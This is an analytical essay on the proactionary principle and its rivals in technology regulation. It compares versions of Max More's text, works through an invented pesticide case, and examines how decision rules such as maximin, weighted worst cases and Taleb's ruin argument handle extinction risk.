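A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of Hansen and Tickner's 88 alarms had carried a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a country, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been about 41 per cent (0.99^88). A record of that length therefore gives little reason to think the danger was zero rather than 1 per cent. It is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because anyone around to examine the record will find that extinction has not happened.

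## The proactionary principle: its text and how it decides a case

Regulators who give up the precautionary principle need another way to decide about new technologies. Max More has revised his proposed replacement, the proactionary principle, several times since 2004, and the versions differ in how much they require of decision-makers.

### The Vital Progress Summit

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, prompted the first version of the principle. The council, which advised George W. Bush, examined genetic control over children, drugs that alter mood and memory, genes that strengthen muscles, and ways of lengthening life. Besides listing the pros and cons of each, the council wanted to know what people hope to gain from such technologies and what place biotechnology has in a good life, as *The New Atlantis* (2004) explained when it introduced a symposium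 on the report.

The Extropy Institute answered with the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference held from 15 to 29 February 2004, where keynote speakers wrote statements and other participants debated them. *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), which the institute issued the day before the summit opened, promised a "ProActionary Statement" to counter both the council's report and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology. The institute had therefore chosen its opponents and the word "proactionary" before the discussion began. A second release from the Extropy Institute (2004) said that the keynote speakers would counter the report. But one of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, called technology a double-edged sword in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), saying that it has brought longer lives and also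 new dangers.

The principle that More wrote after the summit is a rule for weighing risks. It can be used to answer someone who wants to forbid a memory drug because it may be unsafe, but not someone who thinks the drug would make our lives worse even if it worked perfectly. The second objection is the deeper worry in the council's report, so the report needs a different answer than the precautionary principle does.

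### How the text changed

More issued version 1.0 as a draft for public comment. It opens with a short statement that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". When somebody proposes a restriction, people should therefore judge the risks and opportunities by the available science, and count both what the restriction costs and what it prevents us from gaining. They should favour measures that are proportionate to the likely effects and have a high expected value, and they should protect the freedom to experiment. Seven factors follow:

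1. Those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof.
2. Evaluate risks by the science, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Estimate what we would lose by abandoning a technology, including the risks of whatever people would use instead.
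6. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. Discount the harm if people can adapt to it, and keep the restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing among restrictions, put human life before other species, and human health before the environment. Put immediate, more certain and irreversible harms before distant, less certain and passing ones.

In 2005 More rewrote the short statement. The first version applied only when somebody proposed a restriction. The new one gives responsibilities to everyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, so a company launching a product now has duties too. All of them must count restrictions and lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects".

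In the July 2005 version of the principle, More announced nine components but listed ten. By November, when he sent an "almost-final" text to the institute's mailing list, he had merged two overlapping components about priorities and added one about respecting people's different values, which kept the total at ten.

The most important additions concern how to reach a decision. In 2004 More had asked for science in place of popular perception, without saying how to get it. Now he wanted explicit forecasts, a published forecasting procedure, disinterested experts, somebody appointed to argue the opposite case, and review panels. A company that forecasts a huge benefit would have to submit its forecast to the same examination as someone who warns of harm. More also required decision makers to consider the interests of everyone the technology might affect, to let those people contribute, and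 to set a trigger for revisiting the decision, far enough ahead that conditions may have changed.

More shortened the list to five "Pro-Actions" for a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013). He moved the burden of proof into a preamble and dropped the ranking of humans above other species. He added a liability rule that whoever is responsible for harm, whether the producer or the user, should bear its cost and make restitution quickly. He also asked organizations to record their assumptions and forecasts and compare them with what happened, because people tend to revise their memories to fit later events.

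| | 2004 | November 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Seven factors | Ten components | Five Pro-Actions |
| Burden of proof | On those who would restrict | The same | The same, but in the preamble |
| Forecasting | Use available science | Explicit, published and reviewed | The same, with more techniques |
| Affected parties | No requirement to hear them | Hear them and consider their interests | The same |
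| Revisiting the decision | No requirement | A trigger in the future | Continued tracking of results |
| Restitution for harm | Only in the accompanying essay | Not among the components | Required |

### A new pesticide

More called the 2013 chapter an overview and did not work through a case in it. The 2005 version is the easiest to follow as a procedure. A pesticide is a suitable example because its harms are usually recoverable. All figures here are invented.

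Suppose a company wants to sell a new insecticide for oilseed crops. Farmers now use an older spray, which makes some farm workers ill. Each year, the new one would save $50 million more of the oilseed crop and prevent illness costing $10 million. But it kills bees in the laboratory. If it also killed them in the fields, fruit growers would lose $60 million a year for lack of pollination. The bees would recover within about three years once the spraying stopped. The fruit growers want a ban.

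1. *Guard the freedom to innovate.* The agency starts from the assumption that farmers may use the new spray. The fruit growers have to make the case for a ban.
2. *Use objective methods.* The agency picks experts with no stake in the result, asks one of them to argue against the others, and publishes their method. They estimate a 30 per cent chance that the spray harms bees in the fields.
3. *Be comprehensive.* The agency asks what would follow from a ban as well as from approval. After a ban, farmers would go on using the older spray and workers would go on falling ill.
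4. *Be open.* The agency hears from farmers, workers, fruit growers and beekeepers. The beekeepers explain that their bees visit the crop mainly while it is in flower. This suggests another option, which is to approve the spray but forbid its use in those weeks.
5. *Simplify.* The agency compares the options in one small table and does not try to model every insect in the country.
6. *Prioritize and triage.* The workers' illness ranks above the danger to bees, because it affects humans and the agency already knows about it. The damage to bees would also be temporary, which lowers its priority further.
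7. *Apply measures proportionally.* A 30 per cent chance of losing 60 million a year is significant in both probability and severity, so the agency may consider restrictions. But fruit growers could adapt by renting hives, which would reduce their loss to 40 million, including the rent. If farmers also stopped spraying during flowering, the loss would be only 10 million.
8. *Respect tradeoffs.* A district with many orchards and little oilseed may care more about bees than the rest of the country does. The agency lets such districts adopt stricter rules.
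9. *Treat symmetrically.* Insects that eat the crop are a natural threat and the spray is an artificial one, but a million dollars of damage counts the same in either case.
10. *Renew and refresh.* The agency will look at the decision again in three years. Meanwhile it allows a few districts to spray during flowering as a trial.

The flowering rule would spare some insects but cost $6 million in oilseed a year. The table compares each option with a ban, in millions of dollars a year.

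| Decision | Oilseed saved | Illness prevented | Expected loss of fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the spray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve it without conditions | 50 | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 48 |
| Approve it except during flowering | 44 | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 51 |

The agency therefore approves the spray with the flowering rule. If bees in the trial districts do well, it can drop the rule in three years and farmers will gain the other 6 million.

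A regulator who followed the Rio Declaration and considered the loss of bees serious could easily have made the same decision, because the flowering rule is a cost-effective measure against that loss.

### Whether the principle is neutral

In 2006 More described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". Yet its first component puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. Whether the two are compatible depends on what that person has to prove, and More did not set a standard for that.

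Suppose the fruit growers must show that the spray will more likely than not harm bees. They can show only a 30 per cent chance, so they fail, even though the flowering rule is worth 3 million a year more than unconditional approval. As in the solvent example, a fixed standard of proof sometimes leads to the wrong decision. Here it wrongly favours innovation whenever the chance of harm is between 20 and 50 per cent.

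If the fruit growers instead need only show that the restriction has the higher expected value on the best available estimates, they succeed. The burden of proof then matters only when the options have equal expected value or nobody can make a usable estimate. On this reading, More weighs innovation and caution evenly, and favours innovation only when the weighing is inconclusive. This is probably the best way to reconcile his two claims, but the principle is still not neutral in practice, because new technologies often lack usable estimates and the innovator wins whenever they do.

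Other components also favor new technology. The agency discounts a technology's harms if people can adapt to them, but More does not ask it to discount the benefits if people could manage well without them. The agency also gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and most harms of a new technology are hypothetical at first. By 2013, More was no longer presenting the principle as neutral. He still promised a balanced view of opportunities and risks, but warned readers not to confuse this with being "middle-of-the-road".

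In the same chapter, he wrote that the greater the uncertainty, the less justification there is for major policy changes. This protects innovators where no rules exist yet, but it could work against him where regulators already require a licence, as they do for medicines, because there it protects the licensing system.

A supporter could accept that the principle is biased and argue that it ought to be, because freedom is valuable in itself. We could then put the value of freedom in the table. If the farmers' freedom to choose when they spray is worth more than 3 million dollars a year, unconditional approval is the better decision. Fruit growers could see the value the agency placed on that freedom and dispute it. A burden of proof has a similar effect on the decision, but nobody has to state the value.

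Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, placed the precautionary and proactionary principles on a single scale of how much we should know before we act, rather than treating them as opposites. They called the two ends of the scale cartoon versions, since nobody seriously wants to release wholly unknown chemicals everywhere or to end all industry. They thought More could present the principles as opposites only by describing precaution in extreme terms. The two principles differ mostly in timing. Precaution requires more investigation before a technology goes into use, while proaction relies more on watching what happens afterwards.

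They also argued that neither principle is a decision procedure, and that people often choose a principle to suit a conclusion they have already reached. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking for gas and proactionary about wind and solar power. A libertarian may turn precautionary when someone wants to drill near his own land. An environmentalist and an investor could use the same principle to support opposite policies if the environmentalist thinks the worst outcome is pollution and the investor thinks it is a poor return.

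The pesticide example partly supports them. More's components give the agency a way to obtain a probability, but not a way to decide how much a healthy bee population is worth apart from the fruit it helps to produce. If the experts had valued the bees for their own sake at 100 million a year, the ranking of the options could have changed. But the components do rule out some ways of deciding. An agency that banned the spray without asking what farmers would use instead would violate the third component, and so would a company that counted the oilseed and ignored the fruit.

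Holbrook and Briggle proposed discussing the *burden of risk* instead of arguing about the burden of proof. The burden of risk covers who should pay to find out how large a danger is, who should bear which possible harms, and who should repair them. In the pesticide case, the company might pay for a survey of bees while farmers and the company share the cost of any lost fruit. This improves on a burden of proof because the company can be responsible for producing evidence without automatically losing if the evidence is incomplete.

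### What it adds to cost-benefit analysis

Much of the principle is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The economics website Econlib (2007) praised More for appreciating opportunity cost, the value of what we give up by choosing one option over another.

Others saw a resemblance to the law of negligence. In May 2004 Stephen Gordon, commenting on a blog post that quoted More, described a formula Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 American case. It compares the burden of preventing a harm with the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. If prevention costs more than the expected loss, it is reasonable to accept the risk. In the pesticide case, the flowering rule costs 6 million a year and reduces the expected loss of fruit by 9 million, from 12 million to 3 million. Hand's formula also favours the rule, because the rule costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

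More's priorities, however, do not fit well with expected value. He wanted decision makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". But suppose one threat is certain to cost 1 million dollars and another has a 10 per cent chance of costing 50 million, which is an expected cost of 5 million. If we can prevent only one of them, for the same price, preventing the second has the higher expected value, but we would prevent the first if we followed More's priority for more certain threats.

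One of Econlib's readers suggested adding "ceteris paribus" to the priorities, meaning that they hold when other things are equal. This removes the contradiction but makes the priority for more certain threats redundant, because if two threats are equally large, the more certain one already has the higher expected harm.

The components that go beyond a calculation are mostly procedural. They cover steps that a formula does not include, such as hearing from beekeepers or reviewing the decision in three years. Many agencies that use cost-benefit analysis take such steps anyway, so the procedure is not unique to More, but a regulator who adopts his principle has to follow it.

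The writer Kevin Kelly went further than More in calling for continued testing. In his adaptation of the principle in *The Technium*, he argued that small, precise experiments do not reveal a technology's indirect effects. He concluded that people should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists, because nobody can ever declare it "proven safe". An agency that followed his version would count bees every year indefinitely.

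More also departs from cost-benefit analysis on who pays. In the table, the fruit growers' expected loss of 3 million is included in a total of 51 million, which would be the same if the company bore the loss. Under the 2013 version, those responsible for the harm would have to compensate the growers. This makes the decision fairer and gives the company a reason to look for a spray less harmful to bees.

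*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a recent legal defence of innovation, relies even more heavily on liability. Under its general rule, innovation is allowed, and the law holds innovators accountable if they deceive a consumer, violate a right or cause some other harm that money can compensate. It argues that restrictions should come only after innovation. More's principle is stricter, since it lets the agency impose the flowering rule before the spray has killed any bees in the fields.

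### Fuller and Lipińska: risk as a political ideal

More offered a method for making decisions, which the sociologist Steve Fuller and the legal scholar Veronika Lipińska turned into a political programme in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They expect the division between left and right to be replaced by one between "up" (proactionary) and "down" (precautionary). Libertarians and technocrats from the left would form the "up" side, which wants to remake humanity, and traditionalists and communitarians would oppose them.

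In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), Fuller compared humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes, loses only what he can afford, and learns from each loss how to bet better. He thought welfare states had become too concerned with protecting people from threats. A proactionary one would encourage risk-taking, publicize the results, and compensate those harmed. We could then measure progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risks.

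Under More's principle, risk is a drawback that we accept for the sake of a benefit. If two sprays saved the same amount of oilseed, the agency would choose the one less likely to harm bees. Fuller, by contrast, treats willingness to take risks as an achievement in its own right. He also places less value on accurate forecasts. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview with the Breakthrough Institute, he observed that the promoters of huge engineering projects underestimate the costs but also overestimate the benefits. The projects get built, though they might not have been if the promoters had estimated both correctly. More's second component is meant to prevent projects from going ahead because of such errors.

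Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that proaction should be the overarching rule, with precaution as a side constraint that somebody has to justify in each case. He thought this was roughly the reverse of European law. He also argued that experiments and trials only approximate real-world use, and that real-world use is the only adequate test for technologies that combine many sciences.

His historical example is the car. Opponents were right that it would pollute the air and separate people from nature, but catalytic converters and tighter laws dealt with the worst of the pollution, and later generations came to value speed and convenience. Fuller concluded that values adapt to circumstances. But regulation was part of what made the car tolerable. People also tend to approve of any technology they grew up with, even one that made life worse, so their approval is weak evidence that the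 gamble was a good one.

The comparison with a gambler is also imperfect because a gambler usually bets his own money, whereas a farmer who sprays during flowering bets partly with the fruit growers' income. Compensating the fruit growers would meet part of this objection, but Fuller also wanted people to regard everything they value as negotiable, including their lives, and to honour risk-takers through what they leave behind. Someone who does not share this view of death has little reason to accept the bargain, and a state that imposed it would be taking risks on that person's behalf.

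Matthew David and Dora Meredith, who reviewed the book for the journal *Sociology*, doubted that the political division was new, since the left had always had both romantics and technocrats and the right had been divided in similar ways. They objected that Fuller and Lipińska would let everyone steer research by investing money and genetic material, even though people differ greatly in how much they know. This is a serious problem for a theory that measures progress by how knowledgeably people accept risk. The reviewers did value the attempt to bring justice into transhumanist politics, which often leaves access to enhancement to the market.

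### Cascio's reversibility principle

Jamais Cascio, who wrote for the website WorldChanging, was dissatisfied with both principles. The blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes his alternative, which says that when a beneficial technology might do significant harm, we should have a strong bias towards options that let us "step back and reverse the decision". Like More, Cascio wanted people to rely on science, count the benefits they would lose by holding back, and revisit the decision as they learn more. He also wanted them to consider how others might misuse the technology and how it might interact with existing systems.

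Cascio puts reversibility first, whereas More gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones only near the end of his list of priorities for choosing among measures. Cascio proposed that engineers design genetically modified organisms so that people can remove them from the environment if something goes wrong. Food from such organisms would need case-by-case decisions, and regulators should hold off on products that might cause serious or irreversible problems.

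The pesticide figures show why reversibility has value. Suppose a rival company offers an engineered insect that eats the same pests, with the same benefits as unconditional spraying and the same 30 per cent chance of harming bees. On the earlier calculation, both are worth 48 million a year. But if the spray turns out to harm bees, the agency can introduce the flowering rule. Once the bees have recovered, this raises the yearly value from 20 million (60 − 40) to 44 million (54 − 10). The agency cannot do the same with the insect, because it breeds by itself and cannot be kept away during flowering. The chance to correct the mistake is therefore worth an expected 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 million a year in the long run, which a single-year calculation leaves out.

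A cost-benefit analysis that covered many years and allowed for later decisions would include this value. Cascio's principle is useful mainly as a reminder to look for it. He called the principle a heuristic and admitted that the most reversible option will not always be the right one, and that we may be unable to predict the outcomes, or to reverse them at all. More's objection to versions of the precautionary principle that mention irreversible harm also applies here, since an irreversible change may be trivial. Building a house on a meadow may destroy a patch of grass for good, but this alone is hardly a reason not to build.

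Reversibility can count against waiting. Cascio's principle applies to decisions to hold back as well as to go ahead, so if patients die waiting for a good drug, their deaths count as an irreversible harm of the delay.

Withdrawing a technology is also politically difficult. The blog post's author doubted that corporations would give up a harmful technology while it was profitable, and expected black markets to supply whatever governments withdrew. In the pesticide case, farmers who had bought new equipment for the spray would have reason to oppose later restrictions. To keep its decision reversible, an agency might therefore approve the spray in only a few districts at first, so that fewer people come to depend on it.

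## How the two principles handle a catastrophe that cannot be undone

If the pesticide harms bees, they will recover once the spraying stops, and the agency can change its rule. If a technology kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Suppose a company has designed medical machines that copy themselves inside the body and cure several common diseases. If the government allows them, there is a 1 per cent chance that some years later they will spread out of control and kill all 8 billion people. If it forbids them, the diseases will kill 100 million people whom the machines would have saved. These figures are invented. For now, suppose that the government must decide once and for all, and that nothing else threatens humanity.

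Allowing the machines causes an expected 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths, while forbidding them causes 100 million. A regulator who wants the fewest expected deaths therefore allows them, though only narrowly, since forbidding them would be better if the chance of extinction were above 1.25 per cent. This count leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If the regulator also counts one future generation of 8 billion, the expected loss from allowing the machines doubles to 160 million, and forbidding them is better.

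Moving the burden of proof makes no difference here. The regulator in the solvent example wanted 95 per cent confidence. Objectors cannot prove that the machines will kill everyone, and the company can show that they are 99 per cent safe, so the regulator allows the machines whoever has to supply the proof. Using the same standard, the regulator kept a solvent off the market because of a 10 per cent chance that it would poison a water supply, but accepts a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

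### Which of More's components decides

More's text of November 2005 has no separate component for extinction, so the general ones have to apply. Under the seventh component, the government may consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". Extinction is clearly severe, but More gave no figure for a significant probability. If 1 per cent is too low, the government may not consider a restriction, however many people might die. If 1 per cent is high enough, the government may consider a ban. Because nobody can adapt to extinction, it also cannot discount the harm as it did when fruit growers could rent hives.

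A supporter would probably reply that the worse the harm, the lower the probability that counts as significant. Most people ignore a 1 per cent chance of rain but would refuse to board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. This is the sensible reading, and it fits the short statement at the head of the principle, which favours measures proportionate to both the probability and magnitude of the effects. But the word "both" suggests two separate tests, and an extremely severe harm could fail the probability test.

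The sixth component of the Proactionary Principle ranks threats to guide the choice of measures against side effects. If we apply its priorities to the choice between the patients and humanity as a whole, most of them favour the patients.

| Priority | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Immediate threats before distant ones | The patients, who are dying now |
| Known threats before hypothetical ones | The patients, whose diseases doctors already understand |
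| More certain threats before less certain ones | The patients, who will certainly die without the machines |
| Irreversible effects before transient ones | Humanity as a whole, which could not recover |

More put the last two priorities in the same clause and did not explain what to do when they conflict. The last one is itself unclear, because each patient's death is also irreversible. It supports a ban only if we consider the harm to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals.

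The verdict therefore depends on where in More's text an official starts. One who begins with the seventh component and finds 1 per cent too low will never reach the priority for irreversible harms. Another might begin with the short statement, compare 80 million expected deaths with 100 million, and allow the machines. A third might count future generations among the "potentially affected parties" whose interests the fourth component protects, and forbid the machines. All three could be following the text in good faith. In the pesticide case, this vagueness did little damage because the agency could correct a mistake later.

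Max More could have repaired the proactionary principle by ranking irreversible harm to everyone above all other considerations. This would hardly have changed how the principle treats pesticides, drugs or most other inventions, but it would have made the principle precautionary for the few technologies that might end humanity.

### Learning from results requires survivors

Supporters of proaction expect people to watch what a technology does and correct their mistakes. Max More wanted decision makers to revisit their decisions, and in 2013 he added that whoever caused harm should pay for it. If machines kill everyone, nobody will be left to revisit the decision or to pay or receive compensation.

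In 2002, Bostrom listed the futility of trial and error among the features that set existential risks apart. People learned to handle poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these dangers recurred and left survivors. He warned against waiting for a visible demonstration of a new danger before acting, since the demonstration might itself end humanity. Taleb and colleagues use the financial crash of 2008 to illustrate how a record of stability can mislead. Markets had looked stable since the 1980s, so people who relied on the statistics did not see that banks had become dependent on one another and could fail together.

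Some learning is possible without a disaster. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help us estimate the chance of a large one, but he thought most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. The company could test its machines in a sealed laboratory, and good results might lower the 1 per cent figure. But Taleb and colleagues argue that in some complex systems no controlled experiment can reveal every effect of a release. A trial that more closely resembles a real release teaches more, but it is also more dangerous. The agency could try the spray in a few districts without endangering bees elsewhere, whereas machines that copy themselves might spread beyond their test district.

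A principle for new technologies also has to work when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose the government accepts a hundred technologies like the machines, one after another, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Forbidding all hundred would let 10 billion people die of disease over the generations, while allowing them all would cause an expected 0.63 × 8 billion, or about 5 billion, deaths. Somebody who only counted deaths would therefore approve a policy that would probably end humanity, because extinction can kill only the people alive at the time.

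To keep the total risk from a hundred technologies at 1 per cent, the government would have to limit the risk from each to about 0.01 per cent. Whether a probability is "significant" therefore depends on how many such risks people will take. An official who follows More's seventh component and judges each technology separately could easily miss this.

### Precaution for catastrophes

The Wingspread Statement clearly applies to the machines, but whether the company may proceed depends on the standard of proof, which the statement does not specify. The company would meet a standard of 95 per cent but not one of near-certain safety. Strong precaution protects people from extinction only if the standard rises with the size of the possible harm.

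The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, draw demanding conclusions from a weaker version of the precautionary principle. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that most experts who warn of this risk call it too unclear to dismiss, not likely. In their view, states must act to reduce the danger, but this need not mean a ban. A government with the same duty towards the medical machines could require a safer design, such as Bostrom's suggestion of making self-copying machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild.

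Sunstein had rejected the strong principle as paralysing, but he accepted a narrower one for catastrophes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for taking precautions against the worst case:

- people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss;
- politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future;
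- sometimes people know what might happen but not how probable it is.

The first two are remedies for bad judgement, and a regulator can accept both and still decide by expected value. Such a regulator would take 80 million expected deaths from the machines as seriously as 80 million certain ones, but would allow the machines if the alternative were worse. When regulators know little about an irreversible harm, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor might pay for the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The government might fund a way to switch the machines off.

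The third ground matters when nobody can defend the figure of 1 per cent. If experts can say only that the chance of extinction is between 2 and 10 per cent, the government should still forbid the machines, because the whole range is above the break-even point of 1.25 per cent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this break-even analysis where the uncertainty has limits. The analysis gives no answer if the experts' range runs from almost nothing to 50 per cent, because the chance could then be above or below the break-even point. Sunstein also rejects treating every possibility as equally likely in that case, since we have no more reason to assume that than anything else.

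#### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin needs no probabilities. The worst result of allowing the machines is 8 billion deaths and the worst result of forbidding them is 100 million, so a regulator who follows maximin forbids them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related rule, *minimax regret*, which some philosophers prefer because it gives some weight to lost benefits. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A government that wrongly allowed the machines would lose 7.9 billion lives that a ban would have saved, and one that wrongly forbade them would lose 100 million, so this rule also favours a ban.

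Gardiner defended a restricted form of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. He imagined a choice between one option that gives you either 100 dollars or a bullet and another that gives you either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, it seems foolish to risk it for an extra 50 dollars.

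The medical machines meet only two of Gardiner's four conditions. Extinction is unacceptable and, in this example, realistic. The other two conditions fail because the government knows the probability and people care a great deal about what they would gain. Even if the probability were unknown, the benefit to the 100 million patients would still be a reason not to use maximin. If the machines only whitened teeth and nobody could estimate the danger, all four conditions would hold and Gardiner's rule would forbid them. Sunstein compares such cases to a gamble in which you can lose but cannot really win.

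Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction could then meet the condition no matter how many patients the machines would save. But this reading nearly repeats Gardiner's other condition, that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and it assumes an answer to the question that divides More from his opponents. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule, on the ground that navigation systems rely on several precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

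#### Giving extra weight to the worst case

A regulator can be more cautious than expected value requires without ignoring benefits. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) proposed giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In one illustration, a cautious person weights the best outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. For the machines, success gets a weight of 0.99² = 0.9801, which leaves 0.0199 for extinction, almost twice its probability. The weighted loss is 0.0199 × 8 billion, or about 159 million lives, which exceeds the 100 million the machines would save, so the regulator forbids them. The regulator would allow them if they saved 200 million.

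Buchak thinks that reasonable people can differ in how much risk they accept for themselves, but that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She was writing about future people who will live with climate change, but her argument fits the machines well, because 8 billion people would bear a risk that most of them never accepted. It also weakens More's appeal to the freedom to innovate, since an inventor who is comfortable with risk would also be endangering the lives of more cautious people.

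This argument works even when the probabilities are known, which makes it more useful here than Gardiner's. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the more general claim that avoiding risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than disliking unknown probabilities. This argument's weakness is that nobody can say exactly how cautious a reasonable person may be, and we would allow the machines if we used the plain probabilities but forbid them if we used the squared ones.

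#### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues do not use such weights. They reserve the precautionary principle for dangers that could spread widely and end in *ruin*, a loss from which a whole system can never recover, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. They accept cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harms, but they would forbid any action that could end in ruin unless it were changed to remove that possibility.

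Taleb and colleagues argue, among other things, that people who keep taking a risk of ruin, even one as small as one in ten thousand, will almost certainly be ruined eventually. Repeating an ordinary bet makes the average result more predictable, but a ruined gambler cannot keep playing until the results average out. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

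The mathematics holds only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. Suppose each new technology is half as dangerous as the one before, with extinction risks of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. The total risk then stays below 2 per cent, no matter how many technologies follow. The argument therefore counts against taking such gambles for ever, but not necessarily against taking a single one, particularly one that makes later gambles safer. Taleb and colleagues would answer that if a "one-off" risk seems reasonable today, another will seem just as reasonable tomorrow. This is a fair warning about principles like More's, which people will apply to one invention after another.

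They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, because they measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long, and extinction lasts for ever. Even a tiny chance of extinction then has an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can justify. This argument is too strong, because it would rule out the machines as firmly at a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as at 1 per cent. They add that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also ends a future that people value. That claim is plausible and does not require the harm to be infinite.

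People also disagree about which technologies can cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab objected that their scenario ignores biology, since a modified crop would have to become the only one that farmers plant anywhere, and a new disease would then have to wipe it out. Taleb and colleagues think we can tell whether a danger is global by studying how a system's parts connect, without knowing the details of the harm. But judging whether a problem in one field could lead to worldwide famine takes knowledge of plants as well as of probability.

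### When restraint could also end in catastrophe

So far in this example, a ban on the machines has led to deaths without endangering humanity. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a plague that would kill everyone, and the machines would stop it. The chance of extinction is then 1 per cent with the machines and 2 per cent without them.

| Rule | No other threat | 2% chance of a plague |
|---|---|---|
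| Fewest expected deaths | Allow | Allow |
| Company must prove near-certain safety | Forbid | Forbid |
| Maximin, without conditions | Forbid | Tie |
| Extra weight on the worst case (squared) | Forbid | Allow |
| No risk of ruin | Forbid | Both options forbidden |

A regulator who must avoid every risk of ruin now cannot comply, because releasing the machines and withholding them both carry that risk. Treating ruin as an infinite loss does not help, since the loss is possible under both options. Maximin gives a tie because the worst outcome is the same either way. A regulator who demands near-certain safety can still decide, but will choose the more dangerous option, because the demand applies only to the risks of the machines. The regulator has to compare the probability of ruin under each option to see that allowing the machines is safer.

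This is Sunstein's old paralysis argument in its most serious form. Randall's reply, that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely balanced, is less reassuring here because the rule applies to each danger that is large enough, even if the two are unequal. Sunstein came to see maximin as attractive under uncertainty, but warned that eliminating the worst case can impose high risks and costs of its own, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", and create new risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

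A defender of precaution can reply that the evidence for the two dangers is seldom equally good. Engineers might have a tested account of how the machines could escape, while the plague is only imagined. Steel's consistency test lets the regulator require enough evidence to exclude the plague but not the escape, so that the principle recommends a ban without also recommending against it. If the evidence for both is good, however, the test cannot resolve the conflict, and the regulator has to find a third option, such as developing a vaccine, or choose the smaller risk.

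### Very small probabilities

Extinction also causes difficulties when its probability is tiny. Suppose someone claims that a new paint has one chance in a trillion of killing everyone. The expected toll is 0.008 of a death, which a regulator who counts only living people can ignore. But if humanity's future could contain 10^16 people (ten million billion), the expected toll is 10,000, and a regulator who counts them would have to ban a harmless-looking paint. A chance of one in a thousand trillion would reduce that toll to 10, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two probabilities, so anyone who can imagine a disaster could use this reasoning to stop almost anything.

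Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic, and Resnik requires scientific arguments that make a threat plausible. Both requirements exclude the paint. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for over 3 billion years. But only survivors can examine that record, which is why Bostrom hesitated to rely on a similar one.

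Regulators who ignore risks of extinction below a minimum probability would also have to apply that minimum to the whole programme. If they applied a minimum of 0.1 per cent to each stage separately, the company could release its machines in a hundred stages, each with an independent risk of 0.01 per cent. Every stage would pass, though the total risk would be about 1 per cent.

These puzzles sometimes justify distrusting calculations about extinction, but they don't justify dismissing a well-supported risk of 1 per cent. A person would not bet their family's lives on avoiding a risk of that size, which is about twice the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards.

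### Bostrom's footnote and maxipok

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom claimed that we must base our decisions on subjective probability, as the physicists had to before the first atomic test. In the second footnote, he called this "the core wisdom of the so-called Precautionary Principle" and wrote that any stronger interpretation, such as one about who bears the burden of proof, "can easily become unreasonably simplistic".

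The machines illustrate Bostrom's complaint about the burden of proof, since a fixed standard of proof can let through a risk of extinction whichever side has to meet it. The rule he accepted is also rather different from the Rio text, which only rules out one excuse for delay. Under Bostrom's rule, governments should act on their best estimate, which may favour going ahead. More, who wanted explicit forecasts, could have agreed with that. Bostrom wrote the footnote before More published his principle, and it does not place Bostrom on either side of the later dispute.

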